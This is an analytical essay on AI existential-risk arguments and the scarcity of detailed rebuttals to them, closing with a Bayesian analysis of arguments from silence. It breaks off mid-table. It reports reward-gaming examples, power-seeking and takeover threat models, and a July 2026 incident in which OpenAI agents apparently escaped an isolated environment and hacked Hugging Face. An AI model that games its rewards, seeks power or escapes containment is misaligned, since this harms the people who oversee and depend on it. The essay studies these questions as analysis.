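# Why AI risk arguments get few detailed rebuttals, and what that shows

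## What are the AI risk arguments, and what would count as answering them?

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. For a long time, such arguments circulated mainly among a small number of philosophers, programmers and bloggers. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they have reached newspapers, heads of state and the managers of the companies that build AI. People who accept the arguments have written about them at great length. Most experts who don't accept them have answered briefly or not at all, perhaps because the arguments are hard to answer, or perhaps because few people have thought them worth the trouble. Judging between these explanations requires some idea of what the argument is and what sort of reply would answer it.

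### The argument in two premises

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Here "destroy" covers extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The philosophers consider the next few thousand years, though they think the reasoning applies to shorter periods too.

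Proponents support the first premise by pointing to the speed of recent progress and the talent and money behind it. They also argue that once AI systems are about as good as people at designing AI systems, each generation can design a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. AI might be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence, for example if millions of human-level systems were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

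The second premise is less intuitive because it is not clear at first why a powerful machine would destroy anybody, but two ideas support it.

One AI risk argument concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour, and the behaviour they reward can differ from the behaviour they want. Researchers trained a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was put in a setting full of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. These cases are harmless, but the worry is that the same kind of mismatch will persist in far more capable systems and that nobody will notice it in time.

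A goal that differs from ours need not be dangerous, though. Cappelen and his co-authors themselves imagine a powerful system that cares only about obscure mathematical questions and leaves people alone. The other idea, instrumental convergence, is meant to show why such a system could still be dangerous. It is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The mathematical system would need computers and electricity, and it could not prove theorems if somebody switched it off. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration, in which a machine with the task of making as many paper clips as possible ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The machine has no malice towards humans, who are simply in its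 way.

So the alignment problem is a reason to expect AI systems with goals that differ from ours, and instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that such systems will compete with us for power whatever those goals happen to be. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spells the reasoning out in six steps, with 2070 as the horizon:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
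2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will scale until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

### Who makes it, and who rejects it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell are the standard book-length versions of the argument. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller (Singal, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*). There are also journal articles, long reports such as Carlsmith's, and public statements. *A Taxonomy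 of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several such statements, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and Geoffrey Hinton's interview on receiving the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Much of the detailed work is on internet forums, especially LessWrong, where the people most worried about AI have argued with one another for years. The subject reached a much wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives.

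Some of the field's most eminent scientists reject the argument. The best known is Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who won the Turing Award for his part in founding modern AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that its dominance of public debate does harm. The linguist Emily Bender objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert on the matter. These critics mostly speak in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the sceptical case gets far more attention in the media than in academic work.

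### Four levels of engagement

Replies to the argument can be sorted into four levels of depth. A dismissal rejects the conclusion without giving a reason against any particular step. A single objection gives one reason against one step. A detailed rebuttal states the opposing argument fairly, identifies the step that fails, and gives reasons that other people can check. A rival account works out an alternative picture of what will happen. The levels measure only depth, and a reply at any level can be right or wrong. Replies to the second premise include examples of all four.

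The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, is a dismissal that gives none of LeCun's reasons. But in a Paris lecture two weeks earlier, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That is an objection to the first premise. The levels therefore apply to replies rather than people, and someone who has seen only the headline may badly underrate LeCun.

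The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker holds that scenarios like the paper clip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* (2026). This objection counts against the view that intelligence brings ambition with it. But a defender of instrumental convergence would answer that the machine seeks power because power is useful, even if it has no desire to dominate. A detailed rebuttal has to address that answer.

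In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Carlsmith's six steps, lists where others have attacked them, and focuses on instrumental convergence. He points out that Bostrom's statement of it joins two claims: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue it. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument also requires that AI systems would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds that the leading defences do not establish it. In his view, the familiar examples of misalignment are too mild, and many come from very simple systems. A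 system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned without being dangerous.

Thorstad's evidence includes a small test. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He invites readers to try the same with any model they like. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical plan is a poor guide to what it will do with tools and a target. In July 2026, as Singal recounts, a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That is a very long way from conquering the world, so it does not refute Thorstad either. But a reader can see which facts would count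 for and against his claim, which is impossible with "zero concerns". He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the step, and leaves open whether a better argument could.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar argument against Cappelen and his co-authors. Even if AI systems pursue power, he writes, we can't infer how much of it they will pursue or what they will give up to get it. He compares them with nation-states, which favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, yet nobody concludes from that alone that nation-states will destroy humanity. To conclude that, one would want a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Cappelen and his co-authors had also cited a spreadsheet of alignment failures to show the weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which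 people rate a model's answers. Svarc found that half of the examples were older than the method.

Careful engagement with an argument can end in a mixed verdict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally models the same step, the claim that artificial agents will pursue power by default. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He adds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which should worry readers who find the rest of his conclusion reassuring.

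Rival accounts are rarer. Shard theory, which the alignment researcher Alex Turner developed with Quintin Pope, bears on the second premise. Roughly, it holds that training gives a system many partial drives, each active in certain situations, much as upbringing leaves a person caring about many different things. On this view the machine has no single goal to push to the limit, so the paper clip story starts from the wrong kind of mind. Shard theory does more than find a hole in the argument, because people can use it to predict how trained systems will behave, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

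### Inside and outside critics

Turner is also an inside critic, someone who belongs to the AI safety community and disputes its risk arguments. He wrote his doctorate on alignment, was one of the most highly rated users of LessWrong before he left the site, and is the lead author of the best-known theorem supporting instrumental convergence, which Thorstad criticises. Shapira, in his debate with Turner, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, introduces him as someone who still shares many of the usual concerns but thinks alignment research is going better than expected. The 25% is Turner's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most people outside the debate would not think of someone with that estimate as a critic of AI risk arguments.

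An outside critic disputes the arguments without belonging to that community. Jordan and Bender are clear cases. Academic philosophers such as Thorstad, who write about the same papers as the community does but reach different conclusions, are harder to place. The distinction matters because inside critics know the arguments well but may share assumptions that an outsider would question, while outside critics may question those assumptions without having encountered the strongest versions of the arguments.

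### Two complaints

People who believe AI poses a serious risk complain that nobody has answered them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 20%, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker sent him objections instead, and Alexander replies to them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive must believe at least one of four stories: that science stalls before AI becomes powerful enough, that humanity bans the research, that powerful systems have no goal of destroying us, or that we can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. They raise difficulties for each story and ask optimists to respond to them one by one, which puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. They have a point that expecting humanity to survive for thousands of years alongside far more capable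 machines is itself a prediction, and sceptics seldom defend it. But a sceptic who gives each story some chance need not commit to any single one, and may reasonably think that people who predict human extinction should defend their prediction first.

Sceptics complain that the arguments are not precise enough to answer. In 2023 Chalmers, who was not hostile, asked on Twitter for a canonical source that set out the argument's premises and conclusion. Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, quotes him after an exchange with Yudkowsky: "I'm still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to provide such a source with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a LessWrong post on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He conceded at the start that the real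 case is not "a crisp deductive argument" and rests on many lines of evidence, which different people weigh differently. Refuting one of his premises may therefore not change believers' minds.

The versions also differ in timescale, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Bensinger expects ruin within five years of the invention of AI that can do hard science at a human level, Carlsmith works with a horizon of 2070, and Cappelen and his co-authors allow a few thousand years. Some writers familiar with the arguments have complained that the arguments drifted over time. Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the basic thrust has stayed the same. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a sympathetic essay of September 2026, concedes that AI researchers tend not to think very hard about how AI would actually kill everyone. Coxon himself wrote that specific scenarios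 are very difficult to convey.

Some outside critics would accept neither description. They say that they have replied and that nobody listened. For example, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real counter-argument is about how the AI industry has framed the debate, and that editors ignore critical voices or put them in the "sceptics box". By the definitions above, this kind of reply is seldom a detailed rebuttal, because it doesn't address the steps of the argument, though it may be a fair point about why people find the argument persuasive.

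There is some evidence that a precise statement draws precise replies. Chalmers published an article with a formal argument about an intelligence explosion, and a symposium on it drew 26 contributions, some of which engaged the article in detail (Chalmers, *The Singularity: A Reply*). The number shows only how scholars respond when someone organises a symposium to collect replies.

The complaint about vagueness is weaker than it was, at least for the second premise. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that the argument must show that AI systems will exhibit a catastrophic kind of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of goals favours killing all humans given the opportunity, and not just some instrumental convergence. Thorstad singles out nearly the same claim as the one nobody has established. Bensinger argues that people are potential threats and use up resources, so most goals that give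 no weight to human welfare would favour getting rid of us if that could be done easily and reliably. Thorstad answers that agents usually care about several things at once, and that no one has shown that the systems we build will care so little about human beings.

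## How few detailed rebuttals had been written before 2023?

Hardly any detailed rebuttals were easy to find before 2023. That year, the physicist Michael Nielsen spent several months working out what he thought about the risk from superintelligent AI. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that he could find nothing as deep as the main risk arguments that made the opposite case, namely that the dangers are mostly of ordinary kinds that humanity knows how to handle. He recommended three short pieces instead, from 2019 and 2022. One was *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. The other two were by Katja Grace and David Krueger, who take the risk seriously but were collecting arguments against it.

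Nielsen was asking for something close to a rival account. People had been writing replies at the lower levels for about fifteen years, and two of those led to long exchanges.

### Two long exchanges

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson doubted that it could. This dispute about recursive self-improvement bears on the first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, and also on the second. If one system could go from human ability to vast superiority within days, nobody would have time to correct its goals, whereas if improvement took decades and spread across many firms, people could learn from the early failures.

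The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which runs to more than 700 pages. It includes the transcript of another debate between them, held live in 2011, and a technical report of about 150 pages that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 on how fast such a process might go. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson returned to the subject once more in 2014. This is detailed engagement, with replies on both sides, although Hanson already knew the people he was criticising. Two of the last 2008 posts listed in the book's contents are Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why". The titles suggest that after dozens of posts Hanson was still looking for the central argument, roughly as Chalmers was in 2023.

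The other exchange began when supporters of the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess it. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, had already debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. In 2012, his LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why he would not recommend the Institute. Karnofsky knew of no suitably concise statement of the Institute's argument, so he first wrote one himself, then made three main objections.

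One objection was that the Institute's remedy would not work. The Institute hoped to design a goal that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue without limit. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that the goal was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and adjust. This objection grants that a superintelligent agent would be extremely dangerous and, if anything, makes the danger look worse.

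Karnofsky's best-known objection was to the assumption that a powerful AI would be an agent. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky said that this kind of software calculates which action would score highest on some measure and then shows the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought that programmers could nearly always choose the harmless option of showing the result, and that a very intelligent "tool" would have no reason to deceive anybody. If he was right, instrumental convergence would not apply to such tools, because it is a claim about systems that pursue goals.

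He also objected that the Institute's scenario depended on many specific things all happening, including a sudden jump from specialised programs to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant or meaningless by the time such machines existed.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply on tool AI alone. He argued that the word "show" hides most of the difficulty, because a machine that searches for the best thing to tell a person must model that person, and its choice of words is an action with effects. A LessWrong commenter had supplied an example in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and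 the machine answers that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people could not always check the advice, for example when the machine recommends a DNA sequence and the resulting protein is supposed to cure cancer.

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing tools earlier. He wrote that many clever people had each proposed an "obvious" solution to the problem, and nearly all of them were different. That is a fair defence, because people who make an argument can't answer every objection before anyone has raised it. Some of the gaps critics find in the literature are there because nobody had raised the objection yet.

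Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, but companies have since built agents on a large scale, including the ones that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, but argued that they would ignore the Institute's safety theory anyway, and that the remedy was security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe agents. His point about testing looks stronger now, since developers rely heavily on experiments with real systems. The tool AI idea also continued to draw replies. Gwern's *'x-risk' directory* lists one from 2016, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, whose title states its thesis.

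By then Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that he had been puzzled by how few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry, probably including the difference between tools and agents, and weren't bothering to engage. After getting to know the AI research community better and seeing how it received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he began to advocate funding work on the problem.

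The most thorough outside critic of the period ended up largely agreeing with the people he had criticised. In his summary, he attributes the change mainly to what he learned about the experts and does not say which of his 2012 objections had failed. The objections therefore still need an answer on their merits, whatever he now thinks of them.

### Single objections

Most other replies were much less detailed. In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion before reaching its conclusion. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes that conclusion, which reports "overall skepticism" about an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel also recommended telling the public why scientists felt comfortable, but the conclusion gives no reasons, so taken alone it is a dismissal.

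Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic of the risk arguments, interviewed researchers about AI risk, including the computer scientist Michael Littman. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Littman's view that designing safety measures for machines nobody understands is like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He also thought recursive self-improvement was far from the main direction of AI research. The airbag comparison is an objection to working on the problem now, not to either of the risk argument's two premises. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that researchers have already published a good deal of safety work, and that AI is already in use. The number of publications shows that people can write about safety in advance, but not that what they wrote will help with a superintelligent machine, which was the point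 in dispute.

A common objection was that superintelligence was decades or centuries away and that researchers should wait. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* in a footnote to their discussion of this objection. They reply that safety may take even longer to work out than superintelligence does. But that reply holds only if useful safety work is possible in advance, so it depends on Littman being wrong. It also doesn't refute a good part of Mitchell's thesis, because AI can be harder than people think and still be dangerous when it arrives.

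LeCun argued against instrumental convergence in a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes. He wrote that evolution had built the desire for resources and influence into humans and that engineers had no reason to build it into machines. He also addressed the standard counterargument, that such drives arise by themselves as steps towards other goals, so that a robot sent to fetch coffee would destroy whatever stood in its way. He replied that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build that robot and also too careless to add obvious safeguards.

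LeCun's objection is better than many that his opponents quote, because it states the opposing view and gives a reason against it. Yampolskiy answers in one sentence that LeCun ignores research showing that such drives do appear. That addresses the claim that nobody would build them in, but not the safeguards. The main disagreement is over whether engineers know how to write safeguards that hold for a system more capable than themselves, which is the alignment problem, and neither man argues that point in the exchange.

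Kruel made a related objection. He argued that AI systems are products of research and competition, so each generation has to be better than its rivals at understanding and doing what people mean, or it will not survive in the market. Yampolskiy replied that "better" does not mean "good", and pointed to the quality of most software. Kruel's point describes today's chatbots fairly well, and later arguments over whether they are aligned have raised many of the same points.

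Others argued about how many experts were on each side. The researchers Dubhashi and Lappin called the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small" and added that most leading researchers agreed. The writer Ramez Naam had listed AI researchers who were not worried, and Scott Alexander answered with a list of researchers who were, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Alexander himself doubted that researchers were as divided as the opposing lists suggest. Such lists may help readers who cannot judge the argument, but they don't show which step of it fails.

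### Longer pieces by outsiders

A few critics wrote at greater length. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, generously sets out the risk argument premise by premise before attacking it. For example, he explains that the argument only requires that computers could in principle keep getting smaller and faster, so the apparent slowdown of Moore's Law is no objection. He then offers short counterarguments with names such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus". Yampolskiy calls them too weak to describe and notes that others have answered them. The talk falls somewhere between a list of single objections and a detailed rebuttal.

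Academic journals also carried some sceptical work. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, attacks the first premise by denying that computers can become more intelligent than people. They argue that human intelligence includes imagination, purpose, values and even humour, which machines lack. Yampolskiy replies that machines have already produced novel plans, and that few safety researchers worry about a superintelligence with a better sense of humour. A system could be dangerous without matching every human quality, so Braga and Logan would need to show that a machine needs the missing qualities to gain power. The 2019 volume *AI and the Singularity* reprints their paper alongside two by Seth Baum, who studies both global catastrophic risks and scepticism itself.

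*Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Vinding, 2018) is, in form, the most patient reply. After declaring his deep respect for Lukas Gloor, Magnus Vinding quotes every paragraph in the body of an essay by Gloor and answers it point by point. But Gloor's conclusion was about where people who want to reduce suffering should put their effort. Vinding shares that aim, so he is hard to count as an outside critic, and someone could accept Vinding's conclusion while believing that AI might well destroy humanity.

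### What the catalogues collected

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey names 35 objections under headings such as priorities, technical issues and ethics, and lists about 25 more for future work. He was collecting kinds of objection, whatever their length or source, so these counts don't imply a large sceptical literature. For example, his source for the objection that AI does not exist is a Twitter post.

Only about twenty of the 35 address either premise of the risk argument. Many of the others are about what else deserves attention, whether safety research is worthwhile, or what motivates the people involved. Some don't dispute the danger. People who say that AI can never be safe usually expect worse outcomes than Yampolskiy's opponents do, and those who would let smarter beings replace humanity agree that it may happen.

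Yampolskiy also takes a side in the dispute. He compares scepticism about AI risk with climate change denial, and thinks it difficult for an intelligent person to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. His survey reprints five remarks that Stuart Russell collected and thought the people who made them would soon regret. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Yampolskiy leaves out Russell's refutations because he thinks the remarks too poor to need them. Readers can't judge from such a list how good the best objections were.

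The longer catalogue by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, from March 2023 but mostly about earlier material, sorts objections by the "type of mistaken thinking" behind them, which assumes they are wrong before analysing them. It includes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%, alongside people who reject the whole subject. It also passes over a good point from the professional sceptic Michael Shermer, who had objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any one of which might not happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is incorrect because AI is already harmful, but present harms don't answer an objection about the probability of a chain. One could answer it by estimating each link, as readers can do with Carlsmith's six steps, or by arguing that many different chains lead to the same end. The campaign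 group PauseAI condensed the catalogue to six headings in *Rebutting skeptical arguments about AI existential risks*. It found the sceptics' reasoning generally flawed, but ended by asking for "more nuanced, technical analysis and debate".

Baum's *October Newsletter* introduced two papers, one on the possible use of scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool and one on countering misinformation about it, mainly by keeping the misinformation from spreading. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose, as when tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In 2018 he saw hints of politicised scepticism but no organised campaign, and most of the debate struck him as honest and civil. He considered an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni an exception because it quoted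 a comparison of Bostrom with Donald Trump, for which Etzioni had apologised in a postscript. He also thought some of Pinker's arguments poorly informed. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, which makes his description easier to trust than Yampolskiy's, but he studied their motives and tone and did not measure how deeply they engaged with the arguments.

### The other side's missing papers

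Sceptics complained that the risk case had not gone through the usual academic channels. Much of it appeared on blogs, on LessWrong and in the Institute's own reports. Yudkowsky's 150 pages on the speed of an intelligence explosion, for example, were a technical report of the Institute he worked for. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that the Institute published little for its size and had won few impressive endorsements. He thought that good arguments should have won it more. In his view, it tended to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality rather than use it to sharpen its arguments. He said that he had not produced a tight case against the Institute, and that its claims were "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible".

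Someone who has spent days working out what the argument is may reasonably give up before identifying what is wrong with it. That explains part of the shortage of rebuttals up to 2012, but less of it afterwards, because Chalmers had already published his formal argument in a journal and Bostrom's 2014 book gave critics a single long statement to respond to.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supports work on AI safety, argues that the standard arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many career changes based on them. If he is right, there were few rebuttals partly because few people, friendly or hostile, had criticised the arguments carefully.

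### Why the count moves

The number of detailed rebuttals written before 2023 depends on what counts as one. If a piece has to state the argument fairly, attack a specific step, and come from someone outside the community, Karnofsky's critique clearly qualifies. Hanson's posts do too, unless sharing a blog with Yudkowsky makes him an insider. Ceglowski, Braga and Logan, and Vinding qualify under looser readings of these criteria. If single objections count, there were at least dozens.

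The count depends just as much on which venues are searched. The symposium on Chalmers's article alone drew more contributions than all the works just named, and anyone who looks only at blogs and magazines will miss them. It is also hard to say whether to count Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 argument that the AI research of his day would not produce human-like intelligence. It is a long reply to the first premise, but he wrote it before almost anyone had made the risk argument. The works described here are also all in English. A critic who published only in Chinese or French would not appear on any of these lists, though that doesn't show that any such critics existed.

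Most of the lists come from people who accept the risk argument and know its literature best. They would probably have noticed a long reply addressed to them, since they answered the ones they got, but they may well have missed a critical chapter in a book on the philosophy of mind. Low counts are therefore better evidence that direct replies were rare than that criticism in general was rare. The counts also leave out what experts said in seminars or conversation but never wrote down.

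## How much does a missing rebuttal tell us?

A reader who finds few direct replies to the AI risk argument may reason that if it had a serious flaw, someone competent would have pointed it out by now. This is an argument from silence, an inference that something is untrue because nobody has said it, when we would expect someone to have said it if it were true. Historians have used and disputed such arguments since at least Edward Gibbon's time. Typically, someone argues that an event never happened because no writer of the period mentions it.

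Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, notes that scholars usually treat the method as a fallacy. But the silence of a working smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, so the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence can't be right in general. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* describes the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy as "not unsound but simply weak". How weak such an argument is depends on the case.

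### When silence counts

John Lange's 1966 article "The Argument from Silence" gave three conditions for such an argument, which Duncan summarises. There must be a surviving document that doesn't mention the event. Its author must have meant to list every event of that kind. And the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. A chronicle that records every fire in a town would meet these conditions, so if it mentions no fire in 1340, there probably wasn't one. Lange held that even a good argument from silence only suggests its conclusion, and that someone who knows the material has to judge each case.

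Almost nothing in the debate about AI meets Lange's conditions. No computer scientist has promised to list all the bad arguments about AI, and someone who hasn't read Bostrom or Carlsmith closely could easily overlook a flaw in either. The contributors to the symposium on Chalmers's article came closer to meeting the conditions, since they had agreed to comment on a particular text. If all 26 had found nothing wrong with it, that would be much stronger evidence for its argument than the silence of 26 scientists who hadn't read it.

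In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew replaced all-or-nothing conditions with probabilities. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out McGrew's three questions. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is it that he would have recorded it? If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know of it? Multiplying the answers gives a rough chance that we would have heard of the event if it happened. If each answer is 90%, that chance is 73%, and a historian who began at even odds and finds no record becomes 79% confident that the event never happened. If each is 67%, the chance is 30%, and the historian's confidence stays below 60%.

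The same questions apply to a rebuttal. If the risk argument has a flaw, would a competent person notice it, would they write it up, and would the reader come across the result? The writing is probably the least likely step. Researchers have many reasons for not answering, including the hope that a colleague will do it, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Karnofsky, for example, wrote his critique after the Singularity Institute's supporters had asked for an assessment. If they hadn't asked, he might not have written it, and the argument would have been no better or worse.

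Many people haven't searched for rebuttals themselves and have only heard that there are no good ones, which adds steps to the inference. Milstead's main example is the Victorian writer Walter Cassels, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. The scholar J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels took A to know nothing of B "because C does not say that A says anything of B". Eusebius also had to notice the mention and record it, and his record had to survive, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 90%, a historian who starts from even odds becomes 68% confident that Papias did not know the Gospels. If each is 60%, his confidence is barely above 50%. Someone who has read on a blog that nobody has answered Yudkowsky is in the same position as Cassels,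 because the blogger might not have looked in the right places.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studies the everyday version of this inference in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup's *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013) lists five conditions that Goldberg thinks are enough to make the inference reliable. Roughly, the person must have a source to rely on, the source must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for the news to come out, the source must not have reported it, and the person must be likely to have noticed a report. A sports fan can reasonably conclude from a lack of news that the team hasn't traded its star player. But in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades,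 on the grounds that he would have heard about it. Poverty had in fact fallen that much, but the news media had said little about it.

Readers may also miss a rebuttal because newspapers don't cover it. A newspaper will print that LeCun has "zero concerns", but it is unlikely to report that a philosopher has found a gap in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, so a reader who relies on newspapers will probably never hear of Thorstad. Rebuttals can also take years to appear. Thorstad's paper appeared in 2026, twelve years after *Superintelligence* and four years after Carlsmith's report. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that no such reply was coming was mistaken, whether or not Thorstad is right.

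A missing rebuttal is more informative if people have looked for one. Duncan gives the textbook case of an FBI investigation that searches extensively for evidence that a man is a communist, finds none, and concludes that he probably isn't one. According to Duncan, *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) rejects the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence in cases like this, where people have actively looked. Nielsen's failure to find a rival account after months of work therefore deserves more weight than a casual reader's impression that none exists.

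### Two worked cases

Bayes' rule combines these considerations. Call the argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and unsound otherwise. Let "silence" mean that no good-looking rebuttal has reached the reader. Then, in the odds form that Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use for silence in general:

odds that the argument is sound, given silence = odds before × P(silence | sound) / P(silence | unsound)

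The likelihood ratio is P(silence | sound), the probability of silence if the argument is sound, divided by P(silence | unsound), the probability of silence if it is unsound. If the ratio is above 1, silence favours soundness. If it is exactly 1, silence is not evidence either way. Young and colleagues give Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. The lack of evidence against the teapot doesn't support its existence, because we would have none whether or not it was there.

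Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that an argument is sound, and that a good-looking rebuttal appears 30% of the time if the argument is unsound and 10% of the time if it is sound. The second figure isn't zero because sound arguments also attract clever but mistaken rebuttals, and the reader may not spot the mistakes. The probability of seeing no rebuttal is then 90% if the argument is sound and 70% if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, so a missing rebuttal raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 56%.

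Now suppose the chance of a rebuttal is 90% if the argument is unsound and 40% if it is sound. Silence is then six times as likely if the argument is sound (60% versus 10%), so it raises a 50% belief that the argument is sound to 86%.

| | Rebuttals are rare | Rebuttals are common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good-looking rebuttal if the argument is unsound | 30% | 90% |
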